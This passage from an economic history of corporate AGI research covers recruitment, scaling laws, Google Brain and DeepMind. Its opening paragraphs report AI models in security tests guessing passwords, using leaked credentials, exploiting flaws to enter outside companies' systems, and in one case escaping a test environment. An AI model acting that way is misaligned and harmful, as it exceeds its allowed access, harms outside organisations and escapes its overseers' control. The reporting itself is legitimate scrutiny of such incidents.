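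Research became riskier once AI systems could act on the internet, because a model can now harm outsiders before it is released. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Irregular, an independent security firm, had given the model a task about a fictional company and mistakenly left it with internet access. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two cases, according to the Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, the model searched the web and found login details that other companies had left in public code repositories.

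Google confirmed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that Gemini had mistaken the websites for part of the test and stopped in each case before doing further damage. Google said it saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked. This may be true, but Google also had an obvious interest in keeping the matter quiet.

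Meta had disclosed a similar breach in August. Its Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw in another company's service while Irregular was testing it. Irregular blamed the same fault in its test environment that had affected Anthropic, and denied that the model had escaped from a secure system or done anything sophisticated. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, also reports that the model changed the other company's internal system. Meta promised to publish a full account after its investigation.

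These accidents were not limited to large companies or to groups pursuing AGI. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. OpenAI also reported a breach in one of Irregular's tests. In a separate, more serious case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

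The Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve every document that might be relevant to that breach. Such a request is often the first step towards an investigation, and it covers researchers' messages as well as formal reports. The federal government took a milder approach in August and invited the leading companies to discuss a voluntary testing scheme.

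None of these reports describes a company that closed or shrank its AGI group in response. Google defended its safety checks, Meta began an investigation, and Irregular said it had fixed the fault and would publish advice on running such tests safely. Better test environments cost much less than giving up the research. Google did change the leadership of its AI work. *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*, a commentary on the change, quotes a report that Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman. It calls the loss of top researchers good news for Gemini and probably necessary, a judgement about products that is unrelated to lawsuits.

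A company that cut back alone would also fall behind its rivals, and their models would still pose a risk. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for an industry-wide slowdown, and the head of OpenAI endorsed the idea. President Trump rejected limits on AI development and said he was more worried that the United States would lose its lead over China.

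## What would push a company to start one anyway?

Even if it never builds an AGI, an AGI group can help a company understand other people's discoveries, attract researchers, and raise the value of computers the company already owns. A founder with enough votes may also want such a group regardless of what it earns. Since about 2020, AI developers have also been able to predict part of what a large project will achieve before paying for most of it.

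### Research as a way to understand other people's research

One of Goertzel's readers expected Google to wait until AGI research had produced something and then buy it. This plan works only if someone at Google can tell a real advance from a good demonstration. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) is named for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. It argues that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows about related subjects. A company acquires much of that knowledge by doing research itself.

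Spillovers therefore discourage research because rivals benefit from it, but they also encourage it by giving a company more to learn from others, since a company with its own researchers can learn more. Cohen and Levinthal tested this with data on 1,302 lines of business. They reasoned that companies that do research partly to learn should spend more where useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because nobody has adapted it to a company's needs. Research spending relative to sales did rise with the relevance of basic science to an industry, but not with the relevance of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies even appeared to spend more when more of their knowledge leaked to rivals, although this result fell slightly short of statistical significance under one of the methods.

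A company that stops learning about a fast-moving field may never catch up, a condition Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". Its managers don't notice the results that should change their minds until learning the subject has become more expensive. In 2004, Google's technology director thought human-level AI was centuries away. A company that hired on that assumption would have employed few people who could tell its managers if the evidence changed.

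A company also can't easily buy this ability when it needs it. Cohen and Levinthal thought that hiring experts or acquiring a firm would help only a little, because newcomers take a long time to learn how the company works. Having a single expert follow the field and report back isn't enough if colleagues can't understand the reports. Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1990 that taking part in a research community may be the best way to keep up with it, according to *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, AcaWiki's summary of his paper.

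Whether a company needed a dedicated group to keep up with AGI research depended on how close that research was to its existing work. A company learns about related fields as a by-product of its daily work, but has to assign people to learn about unrelated ones. Google's search and translation teams were already good preparation if AGI was going to come from learning programs and large amounts of data. But if it was going to come from a theory of cognition, Google would have needed a separate group just to follow the subject.

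The incentive disappears when a company can use an invention without understanding it. Cohen and Levinthal expected new technology to spread faster when its makers built it fully into equipment, since buyers then need less expertise. Similarly, a bank can rent an AI model over the internet without having an AI laboratory. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, also questions the assumption that only people can do a company's learning. Absorptive capacity is therefore a much stronger reason to start a research group if a company wants to build AI than if it only wants to use it, and a dozen specialists might be enough to provide that capacity.

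### Competition for researchers

Some researchers will work for less if they can publish or pursue questions of their own. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists who had received several job offers after their postdoctoral training. It compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which would hide the discount in a comparison between people. Companies that let scientists publish offered about 25% less on average. If the same discount applied to AI researchers who would otherwise earn $200,000, a group of fifty would save $2.5 million a year, or about 15% of the $17 million estimated earlier for a group of that size at Google.

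The discount can also understate what scientists would give up for the freedom to publish. Stern notes that companies may allow publication as a "ticket of admission" to other scientists' discoveries, which makes the researcher more valuable and can raise pay. Scientists also vary widely in how much they value publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give it up without extra pay, while those with more ability and better training wanted more money in return. Permission to publish may therefore appeal most to the people a company most wants to hire.

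Both studies concern biology, so they only suggest what AI researchers would accept from an employer that shared their aims. In 2006 few researchers openly aimed for AGI, and a company that announced an AGI group might have put off as many candidates as it attracted. The success of deep learning in the following decade made companies compete much harder for the people who understood it.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) used US employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Between 2001 and 2021, the inflation-adjusted earnings needed to be in the top 1% of researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities. Researchers increasingly left universities, and those who left were mainly young people joining companies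 with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history, which can most easily afford a research group.

Companies also choose people by their published research. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 computer scientists. The share of new PhDs who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020. To isolate the effect of publication, the economists compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose rejected papers had received similar ratings. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

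Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved permanently from universities to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents. Companies seem to hire researchers for their open research and then direct them towards work the company can own. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, American technology companies let the academics they hired in the mid-2010s keep publishing, but AI companies now share less of their work.

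Computing power also attracts researchers to large companies. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it as a simple reason why researchers leave universities, and reports that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. A large company can let researchers run experiments that they could not run as professors, whatever their salary.

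Pay has since risen far above what Google spent on its engineers in 2006. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees an average of about £2.32 million in 2025, including shares, up from £1.1 million a year earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), citing the Guardian. The largest sums went to researchers. Jacobs's *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* puts the average share award across the whole company at about $1.5 million, seven times Google's in 2003 after adjusting for inflation. At that rate, a group of fifty would cost $75 million a year in shares alone. Meta's recruiting offers in 2025 pushed pay up further.

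An AGI goal gives a company no recruiting advantage once every large laboratory has one. Researchers who can choose among several such employers can also leave easily. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a commentary that relies on another organisation's count, reports that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Universities also still attract researchers. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026) shows that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024, but that all of the growth in the number of new AI PhDs after 2022 went to academia.

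A company can announce an AGI goal to appeal to recruits without giving its researchers a secure budget or protecting them from product work. Competition for staff therefore explains why companies began to talk about AGI better than it explains why they would run a dedicated group for ten years.

### Computers that gain value from better models

If researchers can bargain for most of what their skills are worth, their employer needs another way to profit from them. *Engineering value* (2022), a paper from the Brookings Institution, points to complementary assets, which are things the company owns that become more valuable when the employees succeed. For an AI group, the main ones are data centres. A better AI model leads people to use more computing capacity, and the owner of that capacity earns money even if the model loses money.

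Suppose a new model leads businesses to spend another $10 billion a year on rented computing, and that providers make a 30% profit on it. A provider that gets 40% of the extra business earns $1.2 billion a year, so it can lose almost that much on the model each year and still come out ahead. A provider that gets 5% earns only $150 million. In the investment rule, a large provider has a higher s, the share of the value it keeps, because its reward doesn't depend on keeping the discovery secret. It might even profit from giving the model away, if enough people ran it on its machines.

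This incentive hardly existed for Google in 2006. Its data centres served its own products, and it had no large business renting computers to other companies. In 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026) expected that figure to reach $650 billion in 2026, mostly because of physical infrastructure such as data centres. By November, according to 宁明亮Seerning, the four largest cloud companies were planning to spend more than $700 billion.

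A few billion dollars for research that keeps the data centres in use looks small compared with such sums. But companies built many of these data centres because they already expected AI to be valuable, so the spending is partly a result of their interest in AI and cannot fully explain it.

The owner of a data centre doesn't need its own AGI group, either. It earns the same rent if another company's model uses the machines, and it can encourage this by investing in an outside developer. Research could also hurt the owner by making models more efficient. If a new method answers each question with a tenth of the computing, demand falls unless people ask at least ten times as many questions. And if several companies build too many data centres at once, rents will fall however good the models are.

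### Founders who can overrule other shareholders

A founder can fund research that most shareholders would reject if the founder's shares carry extra votes. Suppose they carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. A founder who owns a fraction x of the company then has a majority if

10x > 1 − x, which means x > 1/11

So a little over 9% of the shares is enough. The founder also bears only about 9% of any loss, so a $50 million AGI project that fails completely costs the founder about $4.5 million and the other shareholders about $45.5 million. A founder who would gladly pay $5 million to take part in the project will approve it even with no hope of profit.

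Page, Brin and Schmidt together held enough votes to overrule Google's other shareholders, yet Google had no dedicated AGI group in 2006. An AGI project also needs someone to defend it against managers who want its staff and money. According to Goertzel, nobody defended Moshe Looks's team once Page became distracted.

How much this power matters depends on whether investors object to AI spending. Arora and colleagues found that by 2007 the stock market valued scientific publications much less than it once did. In the current boom, investors have tolerated very large research costs, at least at OpenAI. Jacobs reports that OpenAI's share awards were due to reach 46% of its revenue in 2025, compared with 15% at Google before it went public and about 6% at the average technology company at that stage. These awards increase OpenAI's losses and dilute its investors' holdings. OpenAI nonetheless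 hopes to list at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to IT之家, though buyers may not pay that much.

Lenders have also been willing to finance AI. 宁明亮Seerning writes that technology companies' borrowing has grown by about 70% in a year and that Amazon's capital spending will soon exceed the cash its operations bring in. This lending is limited evidence of confidence in AI research, because Amazon can repay a bond from its other businesses even if the research fails. Shareholders carry more of that risk. 宁明亮Seerning expects companies to cut pay sooner if they run short of cash and lenders demand higher interest.

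Founder control becomes most valuable at that point, since an ordinary chief executive might have to cut long-term research to keep the job. But a founder's votes don't prevent the share price from falling, which would give researchers who receive much of their pay in shares a reason to leave. Investors could therefore weaken the group even if they can't outvote the founder.

### Scaling laws and the cost of finding out

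All of these incentives existed in some form in 2006, but nobody then had a good way to tell from a small experiment what a much larger one would achieve. Researchers have since found a way to do this for one kind of AI, the language model, which learns to predict text.

They measure its errors with a number called the loss. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gives the correct word a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives it a 20% chance has a loss of 1.61. The overall loss is the average over a large body of text. (Models actually predict words and pieces of words, called tokens.)

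A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how the loss falls as developers use more resources. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) measured this for Google's Transformer design. The loss followed regular curves as the researchers increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

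L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the amount of computing, and L∞ is a floor that more computing can't get below, partly because nobody can predict every word another person will write. A and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that Kaplan's original formulas had no floor and that later researchers added one because it fitted the results better.

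The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls. It is small in many experiments with language models, so even large increases in computing bring modest improvements. The table shows an example with α = 0.05, where computing and loss above the floor are both set to 1 for the smallest experiment.

| Computing used | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
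| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

Halving the loss above the floor takes about a million times as much computing. That is a very poor return by most standards, but it is predictable, because the points in the table lie on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. A developer can run the three smallest experiments, draw the line, and estimate the results of the larger ones before paying for them.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a version that separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

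L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is the floor, and the researchers fitted new values of A, α, B and β. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as it sees more text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) also gives the usual estimate of the computation needed for training, C ≈ 6ND. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, for example, takes about 1.2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text, and developers can use the formula to decide roughly how to divide the money between model size and text.

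These laws greatly increased the value of a pilot project. In the earlier example, the company did best not to start its $30 million pilot if half of the hopeless approaches would also look promising. Suppose small experiments now reduce that share to 5%. Encouraging results would then come from a sound approach 69% of the time instead of 18%. The company would go ahead after 14.5% of pilots, and its expected gain would be about $34 million after the cost of the pilot, even though the promised reward and the original odds are unchanged. AGI research became easier to approve because managers could stop a failing approach earlier and continue a good one with more confidence.

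The forecast covers only the loss, however, and not which new tasks a model will be able to do, whether customers will pay for them, or how close the model is to AGI. A small fall in average loss may reflect a valuable improvement in reasoning or slightly better guesses about punctuation. A company's rivals can also use a published scaling law to make the same forecast, which favours whoever can buy the most computers and strengthens the case for pre-emption.

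### Page's computation and Goertzel's missing concepts

Scaling laws are the best evidence for Page's bet on computation. Developers steadily improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text, without first working out the theory of cognition that Goertzel thought a team would need.

But the laws describe a particular kind of program, which researchers first had to invent. Page had not explained how computation would turn into intelligence, and a simple method such as Mahoney's matching of word strings would have wasted most of the computation. Neural networks, by contrast, can apply what they learn to sentences they have never seen.

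New ideas can also change the numbers in the formula. If a better design raised α from 0.05 to 0.06, halving the loss above the floor would take about 100,000 times as much computing instead of a million. This seemingly small change would cut the cost of a large advance by nine tenths. For a company that spends billions of dollars on training, researchers with such ideas may be worth even the pay they now receive. Page was closer to right about what a successful project would look like, but Goertzel was right that hardware and ordinary programming would not be enough.

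People still disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whether more scaling would lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, the first director of Meta's AI research laboratory, thinks that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, AGI still needs new concepts, and a company could keep lowering its models' loss for years without reaching it. People who disagree with him can point to how quickly AI systems kept improving through 2026, often on tests that sceptics had expected to stay difficult for much longer.

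Part of the disagreement is over what counts as scaling. Besides using larger models and more text, developers now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them use more computation to work through a question. Someone who thinks computation is enough can count these methods as more scaling, while someone who thinks concepts were missing can count them as new ideas. The recent improvements are therefore poor evidence about whether larger models and more text would have been enough.

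The supply of text is a more concrete problem. Enlarging the model does not reduce the last term in Hoffmann's formula, B/D^β, so a company that has used all the good text it can find will gain less and less from larger models. It can train on the same text again, but the model learns less from repeated text, and *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* describes a later version of the formula that accounts for this. It is not yet known whether text written by models, or practice on problems with checkable answers, can make up for the shortage.

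Nobody has fully explained why scaling laws hold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) discusses the popular suggestion that they come from similar patterns in the data. In ordinary text, for instance, a few words are very common and many are rare, in a regular proportion known as Zipf's law. Without an accepted explanation, anyone forecasting far beyond the largest experiment has to assume that the curve will keep its shape.

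A company can keep spending without settling any of this, as long as each larger model earns enough to pay for the next. With a scaling exponent of α = 0.05, a developer that has just spent $100 million on training would have to spend $10 billion to reduce the loss above the floor by about a fifth. The scaling law doesn't predict whether customers will find that reduction extremely valuable or hardly notice it.

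## What did Google do between 2007 and 2022?

Google gave outsiders few signs of an AGI project in the first years after Goertzel's visit. In August 2011 it let AGI researchers hold their fourth annual conference on its campus in Mountain View. Al Fin's *Wealth of Papers from Recent Artificial General Intelligence Conference* (2011), an enthusiastic blog post, called the meeting an important step in the field's thinking. Moshe Looks, whose small AGI team Google later cancelled, was one of the three editors of the proceedings. Karnofsky and Tallinn recorded that at an earlier conference in Oxford he had urged AI developers to listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AGI, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". So at least one person at Google discussed AGI openly and took it seriously. But lending out a lecture hall costs a company almost nothing, so the conference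 is weak evidence that Google planned to work on AGI.

### Google Brain

A more important project began the same year, and its founders did not describe it as AGI research. Jeff Dean, an engineer who had built much of the software that runs Google's data centres, wanted to know how much neural networks would improve if he trained them on thousands of machines. He worked on this with Greg Corrado, a neuroscientist at Google, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who came in about one day a week. Dean also worked on the project part-time at first. Google housed the project, later called Google Brain, in X, its laboratory for speculative projects.

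In 2012 the team published the experiment that made Brain famous. They trained a network with a billion adjustable connections on 10 million still images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days. The images were unlabeled. The network was trained to compress each image into a shorter description and then reconstruct the image from it, which works only if the description captures patterns that recur in many images.

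The researchers then looked for individual units in the network that responded to particular things. The best face detector told faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, on a test where answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8%. Another unit picked out cats with about 75% accuracy, and newspapers wrote mostly about the cats. The network could not label an image as a cat or use the unit for any task, and the researchers found the unit only by testing many units on images that people had labelled. After further training with labels, the network sorted images into about 20,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a large advance on the previous best of roughly 9%.

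Page had said in 2007 that AI would come from a lot of computation, and Brain's experiment seemed to support him. But that autumn, Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever at the University of Toronto won the field's main image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two graphics cards in under a week. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had 1.2 million labelled images and a network design that suited the cards. Large amounts of computation mattered in both cases, but the Toronto group's choice of method made up for having much less hardware than Google's 16,000 cores.

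Brain grew because its work kept proving useful. Neural networks cut the errors in Android's speech recognition by about a quarter in 2012. In 2016 they replaced the older system behind Google Translate, and made about 60% fewer errors than it did in Google's tests on simple sentences. Astro Teller, the head of X, said that Brain had paid for the whole cost of X. Spector and colleagues thought long research at Google should work this way, in steps that each have commercial value. Brain also shows that a part-time project can become a large group, although few such projects can have had the support of an engineer of Dean's standing.

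Brain was not a dedicated AGI group by the tests set out earlier. Its stated mission was to make machines intelligent and improve people's lives, which is broad enough to cover almost any AI research. By 2022 its work extended well beyond search features. Google DeepMind's own summary lists a language model that helps a robot decide what to do, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, and a speech system for many languages.

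### Ray Kurzweil and the purchase of DNNresearch

Google hired Ray Kurzweil in December 2012. He had been looking for money to start a company based on his theory of how the mind works, and Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. Kurzweil's language group contributed to the short replies that Gmail suggests. In 2018 the group released Talk to Books, which searched more than 100,000 books for sentences that answered a question. Talk to Books came out thirteen years after Dyson heard that Google was scanning books for an AI to read, but it only matched questions to passages.

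In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, which had no products and consisted of Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Google, Baidu, Microsoft and the young DeepMind bid for it in an auction, which Hinton stopped at $44 million because he preferred Google. Hinton had spent part of the previous summer with the Brain team, so its researchers knew what Google was buying, and the three newcomers joined colleagues who could use their ideas. Cohen and Levinthal would have expected a purchase to work best under these conditions.

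### Why DeepMind's founders started a company

DeepMind's founders, by contrast, wanted AGI from the beginning. Legg (2014), in *From academia to industry*, recalls that he left academia in 2010 to found the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They meant to combine machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how networks of brain cells work together, and to create artificial agents with general intelligence.

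Hassabis had designed video games and run a games studio, which he closed in 2005 before starting a doctorate in neuroscience. Digitopoly's *Book Review* (2026), on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Hassabis came to like scientific goals but not the slow pace of academic laboratories. It was also hard to gather a large team at a university for a project that might take twenty years, because professors depend on grants that last a few years and on students who leave when they graduate.

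Shane Legg was thinking about how to fund AGI before the three men had a company. In a 2009 blog post, he argued against putting all the available money into one centrally coordinated project with a provably safe design, which he called betting on one horse. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and replacing any that made no progress with teams that had new ideas. Once a team began to make serious progress, the parent would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible. Arrow gave much the same advice for uncertain research. Legg's plan leaves a difficult task to the end, because the parent has to notice serious progress in time and then persuade the successful team to slow down.

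DeepMind's founders seem to have expected little from large companies either. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), Hassabis recalled that when they began, "still nobody was working on it, really." He told Fortune (2026) that he had expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. He said this while explaining why he chose London, where American companies were overlooking good researchers, so he may have been thinking of recruitment as much as research. His estimate was about right, since Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all tried to buy DeepMind within about four years. Both remarks are the recollections of a successful founder, who has an incentive to remember being early.

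DeepMind started with very little money. Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google* describes how Hassabis spent a year getting himself invited to speak at the August 2010 Singularity Summit, mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Google made about £2 million in profit every nine hours in 2006.

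In his 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn, a DeepMind investor, looked to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups for new insights. Karnofsky raised a good objection to the kind of research DeepMind was doing. He accepted that a program could teach itself chess by trial and error, because a computer can simulate the rules of chess exactly. But he thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the entire real world to learn general intelligence that way.

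DeepMind chose games because they are easy to simulate and provide a score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions at random at first, receives a reward when its score rises, and gradually shifts toward actions that led to rewards. In December 2013 DeepMind published results for seven old Atari video games. Its program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and an expert human player at three. The program was general in the limited sense that the same design and settings worked across different games, but the researchers had to train it afresh for each one.

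Karnofsky's objection still applied. Hodson reported that the program that mastered Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks, would fail if someone moved its paddle slightly higher on the screen. Some current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google also doubted that the approach could lead to AGI, because real-world tasks rarely come with a score. However, DeepMind's later program AlphaZero became the strongest chess player yet after only nine hours of playing against itself. Karnofsky had thought such learning possible in theory, but had pointed out that people had written the best chess algorithms of his day.

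### The sale to Google

According to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's history, DeepMind's early backer Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked raising money and needed more computing power. Hodson adds that DeepMind still had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. Both accounts could be true if DeepMind had enough money to continue on a small scale but not to train much larger programs.

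Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned Facebook down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who he thought couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The LessWrong *Book review* gives Google's credible promise of enough computing power as the main reason for Hassabis's choice. Musk, already an investor in DeepMind, also tried to buy the company, and may have drawn Google's attention to it by boasting about his investment to Larry Page.

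Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 without giving a price. Press reports at the time put the price at $400 million to $500 million, and Hodson later put it at $600 million. Google had $56.5 billion available, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, so even the highest figure was only about 1% of that.

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating conditions. DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately from the rest of Google, and Google would set up an ethics board, which Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* on the day news of the acquisition broke. Hodson learned from an anonymous source that the two companies had also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if DeepMind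 ever created any. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, but the companies never published its membership.

It was unusual for a buyer to accept this, since Google agreed to pay for research whose most valuable result it might not control. The protection had an obvious weakness because it depended on what counted as AGI, and a company could use many profitable systems for years without anyone agreeing that they had reached that point. Hassabis had a separate condition about military use. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

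Google had several plausible reasons to buy DeepMind. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, saw the purchase as part of a plan to predict what users want before they ask, which would improve Google's products and help it fend off rivals. Page was also personally interested in AI. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and according to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had founded Google only to create an AI company. Two months after the purchase, Page showed DeepMind's Atari results in an interview at TED and talked about applying the same kind of intelligence to people's schedules.

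Under the pre-emption model, Google had another reason to buy DeepMind if it wanted to keep researchers from its rivals. Nobody had an AI product that could replace search in 2014, so Google had no profits to defend in the near future. But only a few dozen people in the world were expert in these methods, and Facebook was about to hire a good part of them at once. Hodson also thought it was better for Google to have them working at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. Even if Google was wrong about AGI, the purchase could still benefit it by leaving a competitor short of specialists.

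### DeepMind's accounts

British law requires companies to file annual accounts, so DeepMind's finances are unusually visible for a laboratory inside a large company. The table gives its revenue and profit or loss in millions of pounds.

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −282 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | +44 |

DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, according to Hodson, and its revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015. DeepMind did useful work for them. In 2016 it announced that its algorithms had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. Some insiders thought the claim was exaggerated, and one Google employee told Hodson that DeepMind wanted publicity so it could say it added value within Alphabet.

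DeepMind's revenue tripled in 2020 because Alphabet's companies paid it three times as much, and Alphabet could influence that price. An outside customer might have valued the same work at much more or much less, so DeepMind's profit that year does not show that AGI research had become profitable.

Alphabet had covered DeepMind's earlier losses with loans. In 2019 one of Alphabet's Irish subsidiaries waived about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed, including interest. DeepMind lost £1.2 billion from 2017 to 2019, so the waiver in effect turned Alphabet's funding of the research into a gift.

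Goertzel was right that Google could start an AGI group for a trivial sum, but keeping one going at DeepMind's level cost much more. DeepMind lost about $610 million in 2019, roughly 36 times the earlier estimate for a fifty-person group in 2006. That was still less than 2% of Alphabet's profit that year.

Unlike Looks's team, DeepMind kept its funding through several years of large losses. Its public reputation and legal identity made it harder to close quietly, and its reputation grew in 2016 when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. It also helped that Page was chief executive of Alphabet until late 2019. Outside researchers still wondered whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's frugal chief financial officer, would cut DeepMind the way she had halted the expansion of Google's internet service.

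Hassabis did not always try to reduce the losses. Insiders told bdnews24 (2025) that he had worked against some projects that might have brought in revenue. Staff were surprised when he gave little priority to a financial trading project, which had reached exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock before it ended. Around 2019 he declined OpenAI's offer of a joint venture in advanced AI. An AGI group needs a leader who will turn down commercial work, or it slowly becomes a consultancy for its parent company.

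### The failed attempt to gain independence

In November 2018, Google created a health division and absorbed DeepMind Health into it, which cast doubt on the promise that DeepMind would stay separate. DeepMind Health had built an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's condition was getting worse. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that Google would never link the patients' data to its accounts or services. The partner hospitals got three days' notice of the change. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products. The change did not affect DeepMind's AGI research, but it showed how quickly Google could take over a part of DeepMind that it wanted.

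DeepMind's founders had meanwhile been negotiating with Google for years to change DeepMind's legal structure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's managers told the staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

Google had good financial reasons for this. It had bought DeepMind and covered its losses, and by 2021 DeepMind's methods were becoming valuable to Google's products. Hassabis could not easily threaten to leave, because he had sold to Google mainly for computing power and needed more of it than ever. His main bargaining advantage was the loyalty of his researchers, many of whom felt closer to him than to Google. Google might have lost a lot of talent if he had left, but his researchers' loyalty did not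 provide him with another billion pounds.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain under Hassabis. When he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, three engineers said the lab was losing more of its independence, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

### The Transformer

In June 2017 eight researchers from Brain and other parts of Google Research, one of them an intern, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the invention that later changed the industry most. They tested it on translation. According to Steven Levy's history of the paper in *Wired*, one of the eight, Illia Polosukhin, had been working on programs that had to answer questions very quickly, directly on the search page.

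Most language networks then read a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of everything before. A Transformer compares all the words with each other at once. For each word, it gives every other word a score s for relevance, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … )

The network then updates its description of the word with a weighted mixture of the others. In a sentence about a boat entering a lock, suppose the scores for "lock" are 2 for "boat", 1 for "entered" and 0 for "the". If we ignore the other words, these scores give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The description of "lock" now draws heavily on "boat", so the program can choose the Spanish word for a canal lock. Google's translation service got this wrong in 2007, when one of Goertzel's readers tested it. The network learns from examples how to assign the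 scores.

A Transformer doesn't have to finish processing one word before starting the next, so developers can spread its training over many chips working at the same time. The researchers beat the best earlier results for English-to-German translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. Page's bet on computation depended on a program that could use so much of it, and Google's translation and search staff had now found one.

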